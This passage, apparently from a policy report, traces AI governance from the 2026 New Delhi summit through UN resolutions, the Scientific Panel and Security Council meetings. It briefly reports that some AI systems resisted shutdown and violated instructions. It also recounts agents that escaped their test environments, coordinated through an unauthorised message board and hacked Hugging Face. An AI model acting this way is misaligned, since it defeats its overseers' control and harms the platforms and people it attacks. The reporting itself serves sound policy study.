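Only the section on secure and trusted AI comes close to the subject of Bletchley. In it, the governments note that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", of technical solutions, and of policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

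"Security in AI systems" usually means protecting a system from attackers. The phrase could be stretched to cover a system that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developers' control, but the text does not require that reading. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "governance".

The governments had settled this language before their leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February, differs from the final version only in small corrections of wording. Any bargaining that produced the weak passage on security therefore took place before that date.

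The Paris and New Delhi texts differ less on catastrophic risk than on almost everything around it:

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of control | Absent | Absent |
| Nearest passage | "Trust and Safety" | "Secure and Trusted AI" |
| Danger identified | Disinformation | None specifically |
| Bletchley and Seoul | Commended | Absent |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Reaffirmed | Absent |
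| Human rights | Included | Absent |
| Environment | Sustainability as a priority | Energy efficiency and demand for natural resources |

Müller and Spielkamp were therefore only partly right about sustainability. Energy stayed on the agenda, but mainly in terms of efficiency and affordable systems.

### Who endorsed it, and why rivals could agree

Reports give different totals for the declaration because governments kept joining. It had 88 endorsers on 21 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three days later that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The Indian ministry has since added Colombia and now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

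The list includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

None of the three leading governments appears to have published detailed reasons for endorsing the text, so its wording is the main evidence of their reasons. The text left out most of what Washington had reportedly disliked in Paris. It referred to "respecting national sovereignty" and did not mention the UN's new bodies, diversity or inclusion. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration never used that term, so he could endorse it without contradicting himself.

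China had signed in Paris and had even less reason to object in New Delhi. It regularly argues for national sovereignty and for developing countries' access to AI, and the New Delhi declaration supports both. The declaration is also favorable to open-source applications, which suits China because its companies publish many of the strongest open models.

Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement for being unclear on governance and weak on national security. It signed the New Delhi declaration, which is weaker on both, although by its 2025 standard it should have refused again. The more likely explanation is diplomatic. In Paris, Britain refused alongside the United States, but refusing in New Delhi would have offended India and separated Britain from nearly all its allies.

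### What the companies pledged

AI companies also made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first was to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. In the week of the Paris summit, Anthropic had already begun publishing an index of economic uses of its models.

The second promise is about testing in more languages and cultural settings. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes plans for organisations and governments to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. Participants keep "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods.

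This matters for safety because the safety institutes' joint exercise in ten languages had found that models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, so a person refused dangerous help in one language might get it in another. But the New Delhi promise is about how effectively models work for different users, and a company could keep it without testing any safeguards. It also doesn't commit companies to setting a risk threshold or stopping at one, both of which they had promised in Seoul.

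### Was breadth worth the loss of substance?

Critics of the summits can point out that more governments signed as the declarations required less of them and described fewer dangers. A declaration that Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel can all endorse without changing anything they do does little for safety.

Removing the warning about catastrophe did not bring wider agreement among the leading AI powers. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned catastrophe, but the United States and Britain did not endorse the Paris statement, which left it out. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose drafters had also left out the UN, human rights and diversity. People who cared about those subjects lost the most between Paris and New Delhi, since the Paris statement already contained little about safety.

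Defenders of the wider agenda can point to the countries that were missing at Bletchley, where three African and two Latin American countries signed. The New Delhi list has 12 countries from Africa and 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of their governments worry more about being unable to afford computing power, or about models that work badly in their languages, than about what a future model might do.

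Evidence from the UN supports this. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Summit organizers who consult more governments will therefore probably give more attention to development, whichever country hosts.

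That explains why the summit declarations added development, but not why they omitted catastrophic risk. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophe and also promised help with AI capacity. Poorer countries have good reason to care about an engineered epidemic, since their health systems would have the most trouble coping with one. The preferences of the French hosts and the Trump administration explain the omission better than any demand from the countries that had been left out.

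Those countries did not gain much from the text either. Leslie's complaint about Paris also applies to New Delhi, because a charter on access to computing power does not itself provide computing power.

### What came of the promises

The IEA opened its observatory on energy, AI and data centres on 10 April 2025, the date its executive director, Fatih Birol, had promised in Paris. The public-interest platform became Current AI, a foundation that started with $400 million from governments, companies and charities. Its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

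The large investment figures are much harder to check. France's €109 billion combined private plans that run for years, including a data centre campus near Paris, backed by the United Arab Emirates, that is due to start operating in 2028. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in building the very large computing sites it calls gigafactories, which indicated demand but did not amount to construction. There seems to be no public tally of how much of either total has been spent.

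Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) reported over $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and $20 billion for advanced technology companies at the New Delhi summit. Nolan's headline figure was $200 billion. Two Indian conglomerates apparently account for most of the money. Reliance planned to invest $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, so it is too early to judge either plan. Some of this investment might have happened without a summit, since companies often time their announcements to coincide with such events.

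In 24 hours, India recorded pledges from 250,946 people to use AI responsibly, which set a Guinness World Record. Any effects of the companies' data-sharing or language tests are harder to judge because their commitments contain no common measure of success.

### Geneva in 2027, and a new call from Paris

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering a request to end the summits and rely on existing bodies, including those of the UN. But the series has continued. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028.

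The theme in Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The host's plans at least use the word "safe" again. The Swiss environment and transport ministry leads the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, coordinates them as the government's delegate. The preparations include a series of public consultations and events called Road to Geneva.

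Switzerland also wants developing countries to take part fully. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the responsible minister, called this one of the main questions for 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political results. This rule is useful because companies have become both guests and investors in the summit series.

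Some governments returned to the subject of safety before the Geneva summit. On 9 November 2026 the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada released the same text as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands published the Dutch version, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a day later. The governments describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

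This is a marked change of emphasis for Macron, who played down safety at his own summit 21 months earlier. The new text still pairs safety with innovation and the widespread adoption of AI. Switzerland has left its plans for Geneva open enough to include similar language, but it would then have to find out whether the United States would sign a declaration that again mentions the risks.

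## The General Assembly's resolutions, scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly passed its first general resolution on AI in March 2024, four months after the Bletchley summit. Over the next year and a half it passed a second, adopted the Global Digital Compact, and created two bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. The Assembly did this by consensus, in texts that do not mention catastrophe. The Panel raised the subject in its first report, in July 2026. By then the consensus was already breaking down, and in November a Russian draft about the two new bodies passed its committee by only 79 votes to 57.

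### How a draft becomes a resolution

A government that wants a resolution circulates a draft, negotiates it with other delegations in informal meetings and looks for co-sponsors. Most drafts then go to one of the Assembly's six main committees. The First Committee deals with disarmament, and the Second with economics and development. All 193 member states sit on every committee, so the final result usually matches the committee vote. But a committee only recommends a text, which becomes a resolution when the full Assembly adopts it. On most subjects this takes a simple majority, not counting abstentions.

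The plenary usually deals with the committees' drafts in December, though not always smoothly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* describes a day in December 2025 when members adopted 20 of the Third Committee's resolutions on social and humanitarian subjects, then argued so long about procedure that they postponed the rest.

A sponsor can also take a draft straight to the plenary rather than through a committee. The United States and China each did this in 2024, as did the negotiators who designed the Panel and the Dialogue in 2025. Russia instead took its 2026 draft through the Second Committee.

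The UN's own staff must carry out a resolution's instructions, though states may ignore its recommendations. The Assembly often gives the Secretary-General tasks to carry out "within existing resources", meaning without a new budget. The phrase appears in both the Chinese-led resolution and the one that created the Panel.

### The American resolution of March 2024

The Biden administration wrote the first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft of 11 March had 55 sponsors. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* reports that it had more than 120 when the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March.

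The resolution is mainly about using AI to meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 aims for 2030 on issues such as poverty and health. The Assembly recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, reinforce bias, undermine reliable information and violate privacy. It came closest to addressing catastrophic risk when it said that such systems could increase "the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". It did not specify weapons or loss of control, which ministers described in Seoul two months later.

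Some of the provisions would still be useful against severe risks. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment and to let users and outside researchers report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. It also called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot operate within human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. That is stronger than anything the Bletchley signatories asked of themselves, although the Assembly left each government to decide which systems qualify.

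When the American ambassador introduced the text, she said that AI posed "existential" challenges and that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Her example of an existential challenge was AI-generated content that could damage political debate in a year when more than half the world's population lived in countries holding elections, not the human extinction that the word might suggest after the warnings of 2023.

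### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

On 1 July, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building here means helping poorer countries get the infrastructure, skills and money they need to build and use AI. The resolution suggests training courses, joint laboratories and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

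This resolution gives less space to danger than the American text. The Assembly repeated the warning about improper or malicious AI but gave no examples, saying only that it "could pose potential risks and challenges". It also said that open-source software and open models have "potential risks" as well as benefits.

More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American text as more general than his own and thanked the United States for its positive role. He also attacked a proposed American rule that would restrict investment in Chinese AI. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China could cite that phrase against such restrictions, though the United States evidently did not think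 it worth opposing.

Consensus was easy to reach in 2024 because each power let the other have a diplomatic success and neither resolution required a government to change its policy. Consensus also favours development as a subject, because any delegation can delay agreement over a phrase it dislikes and hardly anyone objects to helping poor countries. A narrower resolution, which Tajikistan led in July 2025, applied much the same approach to AI in Central Asia.

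### The Global Digital Compact

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It considered a new international agency for AI but did not recommend one at that stage.

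World leaders accepted both recommendations on 22 September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reported that states clashed over cross-border data flows and the military use of technology. Russia proposed a late amendment on non-interference in states' domestic affairs to the Pact. The Assembly voted not to consider it and then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus.

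The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* says that emerging technologies are creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and that leaders need to identify and reduce those risks and ensure human oversight. "Risks for humanity" could include catastrophe, but the sentence is about emerging technologies in general, and the leaders attached no threshold, test or duty to it.

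### The resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly took almost another year to agree how the two bodies would work. It settled this on 26 August 2025 in its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and again nobody asked for a vote. The American delegation could easily have done so, since it insisted on a recorded vote that same day about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only one to vote against.

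The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises how the main groups explained their support. Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had been flexible but would not give up its priorities, particularly capacity-building and a real role in AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasised the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of people from outside government.

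Under the resolution, the Panel is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, but the text does not specify how severe those risks might be. This omission did less harm than it might have because the Panel could decide which risks the evidence supported. The Dialogue's purpose is to help AI contribute to development and to close digital divides. Its listed subjects start with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and include "robust human oversight", so governments can discuss loss of control there.

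| Text | What it says about risk | How it excludes military AI |
|---|---|---|
| American-led resolution, March 2024 | Bias, disinformation, accidents, malicious actors | Defines the AI systems it covers as non-military |
| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | "Potential risks and challenges" | "Does not touch" military development or use |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "New risks for humanity", some not fully known | Makes commitments only in the non-military domain |
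| Panel and Dialogue resolution, August 2025 | "Opportunities, risks and impacts" | Restricts the work of both bodies to the non-military domain |

### Why the military exclusion matters

Negotiators tightened the exclusion while drafting the 2025 resolution. A June draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only restated that the Compact applied to the non-military domain. The August version added that the Panel's and the Dialogue's activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Panel therefore has no mandate to assess, for example, whether AI in a nuclear command system could start a war by mistake.

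ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a statement by a freedom of expression group about the March 2024 resolution, had already objected to treating military and civilian AI separately. The group argued that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law, and that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" should apply to military systems at least as much as to civilian ones. It also pointed out that there is no agreed way to separate military from civilian uses when a system has both.

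This last argument is particularly strong for frontier AI. A general-purpose model that finds flaws in software can help a bank or an army, and the developer may not know which it is helping. The Panel can study the model itself, since a company built it for civilian customers, but it cannot properly examine military uses, which governments may most want to hide.

The Assembly discusses military AI separately. In the main text of the Pact for the Future, member states promised to keep assessing the risks of military AI. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later it adopted a new text on the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, as the United Nations' *General Assembly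 Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reported. Both texts came through the First Committee. This separation leaves no UN body with a mandate from the Assembly to assess catastrophic AI risk as a whole.

### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to publish an open call for candidates and recommend a complete list for the Assembly to appoint, taking into account expertise, geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed.

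More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved Guterres's list of members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, as the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported. The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although it had let the resolution creating the Panel pass six months earlier. US allies in Europe and Asia did not join it in voting no, and the list included two American academics.

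Ukraine abstained because the panel included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also identified the two Chinese members as Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Ukraine's concern about the limits of "personal capacity" was reasonable, since an expert living under an authoritarian government may find it hard to contradict that government in public. But one such expert among 40 can do little to change a finding that the others support.

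The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which overlaps considerably with the Panel's work. The Panel covers more subjects and has a mandate from the whole Assembly. The report started a little over two years earlier, and the British government funds its secretariat.

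The Panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Up to twice a year, its co-chairs answer to the Assembly in an "interactive dialogue". Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, opened one with both co-chairs, according to a United Nations transcript. Governments can comment at these sessions, but the resolution gives them no chance to approve or amend the Panel's text. In this respect the Panel works like Bengio's report and unlike the UN climate panel.

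The scientific panel's weakness is its funding. The resolution provides for staff support within existing resources and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, provided the contributions are public. The panel's experts are also limited to analysing "existing research" and have no right to inspect a model or see a company's internal test results.

### What the first report found

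The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement under a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". Its seven subjects include the science of AI, economics, security, human rights, culture and child safety, and a first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

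The experts found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. In a passage quoted by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, they wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". They added that evidence of such violations was accumulating and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

In his statement for the launch, Bengio used the word "catastrophic", which the Assembly had avoided. He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) led with this warning, as did many other outlets. Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high on the present course.

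Science cannot guarantee the safety of most complicated technologies, so a government that reads only the headline about the lack of a guarantee learns little about how likely a catastrophe is. The finding about missing control methods is more informative, because developers already sell autonomous agents and would need such methods to justify trusting those agents with important work.

Most of the report's subjects are less dramatic. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* highlights the report's warning about overly agreeable chatbots, which side with users even when the users are wrong, and its mention of severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary from the UN's information centre for western Europe, focuses on inequality. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, so other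 countries depend on technology that they often cannot build, inspect or adapt.

The report also takes up the "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's other project. The Panel is not allowed to tell governments how to resolve it, but the Secretary-General is. At the launch, Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

### The September brief on AI agents

The Panel published a thematic brief on AI agents and misalignment, the pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, as the Assembly's new session opened in September 2026. The brief covered the July attack on Hugging Face. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, summarises the Panel's account, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and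 then hacked the platform.

The message board is the most worrying detail because developers usually test whether one agent will follow its instructions, and a safeguard designed for a single agent may fail when several share information or divide up a forbidden task. The incident also gave the UN a concrete example of systems escaping their developers' control, although people later regained it.

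The Panel gave delegations a timely account, within about two months of the attack and before their leaders spoke in New York. An annual report might not have reached them until the following summer. But the Panel could not investigate the attack itself and had to rely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent researchers had disclosed. If the developer had been less open, the Panel might have had nothing to analyse.

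### The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside AI for Good, an annual conference organised by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups attended, and over 30 of the Panel's members came to present their report. Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, the UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador, co-chaired the Dialogue. López called it the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance.

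The co-chairs of the Dialogue and of the Panel had different priorities in interviews from the day before the meeting, published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Bengio talked about deceptive behaviour by AI and said the world lacked the right tools to govern it, nationally or internationally. López talked about countries that still struggle with basic internet connections. Tammsaar reported a fear among developing countries that AI was advancing so quickly that they might never catch up.

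The written consultations before Geneva had shown the same division, with governments ranking capacity-building first and most other groups ranking safety first. These aims need not conflict, since a country with its own trained specialists is better able to check a foreign model for dangers. But they compete for the limited time of a two-day meeting and of small delegations.

The meeting could not have ended in an agreement, because the Assembly had not asked for one. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs write a summary in their own name, which no government has to accept. This avoids days of negotiation over wording and lets the co-chairs record disagreements. It also means that nobody can hold a government to anything in the summary, and some delegations objected later in the year when Russia drew on it in a resolution.

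The second Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for development. It will be closer to a negotiation than the first, because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Those understandings will inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. During that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Both bodies therefore have about a year to show that they are useful, and the decision could come before the Panel members' terms end.

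### How much attention AI got in September 2026

AI was a major topic of the general debate, the week in which leaders and ministers address the Assembly. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's new president, said in his closing remarks that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke had raised AI, more than had raised climate change or human rights (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). Four years earlier, only five had mentioned it.

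The comparison exaggerates the change a little, because the September 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Leaders who mentioned AI also did not necessarily fear catastrophe. Many wanted better access to the technology, and Rahman's summary gave as much weight to preventing a new divide between countries as to danger. Still, Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's prominence to incidents in which people had lost control of AI systems and to warnings from company insiders. Concern about severe risk was therefore part of the reason two-thirds of the speakers mentioned AI.

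Senior UN officials had encouraged that concern. Days before the session, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that on 14 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent a letter to countries and frontier AI companies about the technology's "unprecedented risks" and called on them to rein it in urgently. Türk cannot compel governments or companies to act, but his letter was a change for human rights officials, who had mostly dealt with surveillance, bias and privacy.

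Guterres told the leaders on 22 September that countries should work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. In the same debate, President Trump dismissed controlling the technology through any "globalist scheme". According to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Trump also promised to watch AI closely and to keep America's lead "safely and responsibly".

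Others wanted more from the UN, for different reasons. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's president, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel in a race without ethical limits. Emmanuel Macron called for the capacity to audit models independently and for every region to develop its own models. Lee Jae Myung, South Korea's president, worried more that AI's benefits would be shared unequally and offered to host a global AI hub.

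The Security Council discussed frontier AI the next day, and several governments issued a separate appeal for limits that week. The General Assembly adopted nothing on AI during the debate, which is held for speeches rather than negotiation. The Second Committee handled the Assembly's next decision on the subject.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The UN's press release, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), gives 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Russian reports give the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions.

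The draft has 13 paragraphs and, like its predecessors, excludes military uses. It affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI for development and supports the two new bodies. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), an article from a Russian legal news agency, adds that the draft calls for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, stronger "digital sovereignty" and narrower digital divides. The draft also restates that human rights deserve protection throughout an AI system's life. None of the provisions reported so far deals with catastrophic risk, although the Panel it supports had warned of that risk four months earlier.

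Most of that content would have passed by consensus in 2024. The objections were partly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before the substantive discussions had begun. That process is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, whose preparatory talks the Assembly had already assigned to the second Dialogue's co-chairs. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

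The United States objected to the draft's substance, saying that it favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally. It probably meant open-source AI, since Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, acknowledged that critics had said the draft focused too much on it. They had also accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations and quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most problematic passages, but this did not satisfy the critics. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no.

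Chumakov gave another explanation in Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. He said that Western states were using various excuses to delay important decisions, and that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future that was not dictated by a few countries and corporations. He also said that some delegations had opposed the priority for developing countries and the concern about concentrated technology. He may be partly right, given Washington's dislike of similar language in Paris, but this does not explain the EU's vote very well, because the EU had accepted capacity-building in every earlier text.

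Other states fell in between. Mexico voted in favour but asked that the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue be respected. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the New York Dialogue. This complaint dates back to the 2025 resolution, which relied on voluntary contributions to fund delegates' travel. Cuba supported the draft's main theme and said that developing countries needed a real role in making AI and setting its rules.

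Of the 183 states that took part, 79 supported the draft, compared with the 117 that had voted for the Panel's members in February. Many of the governments that voted no are among the Panel's strongest supporters, so the result was not a rejection of the Panel. The vote suggests that the "common understandings" due in 2027 will be difficult to reach, because Russia, the EU and the United States already disagree about who should draft them and what they should cover.

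The plenary is due to consider the draft in December 2026. The same states will vote there, so it will probably pass unless some that abstained oppose it. Adoption would add political support for the Panel and the Dialogue, which already have mandates from the 2025 resolution, but it would not bind any state or give either body a secure budget.

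## The Security Council's meetings on AI

The UN Security Council has held four formal meetings devoted to AI, and none produced a binding decision. The latest, on 23 September 2026, was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for common standards and a way to report incidents. The United States, which can veto any resolution, answered that worries about control did not justify new structures for governing AI globally.

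### What the Council can do, and what the veto means

The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. All member states must carry out the Council's decisions, while they need not follow the General Assembly's recommendations. The Council can investigate any situation that might cause friction between countries. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force.

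The Charter does not tie these powers to particular weapons or technologies. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, notes that members have treated even an Ebola outbreak as a threat to international peace. So they could reach the same finding about an AI system. Article 41 also lets the Council order states to interrupt "means of communication", a phrase some lawyers read as covering digital networks.

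The Council has occasionally used its powers to make general law. In resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A treaty could not have bound every state so quickly. A similar resolution could require every government to make its AI developers report serious incidents.

The veto makes a Council rule on frontier AI unlikely. The Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten elected for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so the two governments with the most to lose from such a rule can each prevent it.

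The Council has kept discussing AI despite Russia's doubts because the veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting. The presidency rotates monthly, and members often use their turn to hold a prominent meeting on a subject of their choice.

| Date | President | Briefers | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher | None |
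| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University | None |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | None |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | None |

### July 2023: whether AI belonged there at all

Britain held the first meeting, on AI's opportunities and risks for peace, three and a half months before the Bletchley summit. James Cleverly, who chaired it, said that AI "knows no borders" and that governments urgently needed to shape its global governance. He warned that it could help states and other groups obtain weapons.

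ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported how the others responded. China's ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate guiding principles to keep AI from becoming a "runaway horse". The American delegate was more concerned about governments that use AI to censor or repress people. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI, and said the subject needed expert discussion that could take several years and was already under way in specialised bodies.

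Guterres backed a new UN body for AI and named possible models, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A year later, his advisory body declined to recommend such an agency.

### December 2024: the American meeting

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting a month before the Biden administration left office. He began with AI's benefits, such as finding new medicines, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. He also described the dangers of more destructive cyberattacks and surveillance by repressive governments.

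LeCun told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. He argued that these systems could not really reason or plan, though he expected machines to eventually surpass human intellectual abilities. Nineteen months later, OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in that lasted five days. The break-in does not refute what LeCun said about the models of 2024, but those models' inability to plan was a poor reason for governments to relax.

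Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) records that the permanent members mostly presented their own projects. The United States pointed to the new network of AI safety institutes, Britain to Bletchley and its help for developing countries, and France to the coming Paris summit. China objected to rules written by a few countries. Russia accused Western governments of trying to dominate AI governance and opposed treating AI as a separate subject in the Council.

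### September 2025: Washington changes sides

South Korea's meeting was the Council's first open debate on AI, so countries outside the Council could speak too. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it and compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people or become a beloved companion.

In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio told the Council that AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He warned that without scientific guarantees of safety, such systems could end up irreversibly outside anyone's control. He asked governments to plan for such scenarios "even if their probability is small". He also called for research on verification, because rivals will not trust an agreement they cannot check.

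Choi was more concerned that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. She asked for smaller systems that need less data and computing power, and for models that work well in more languages.

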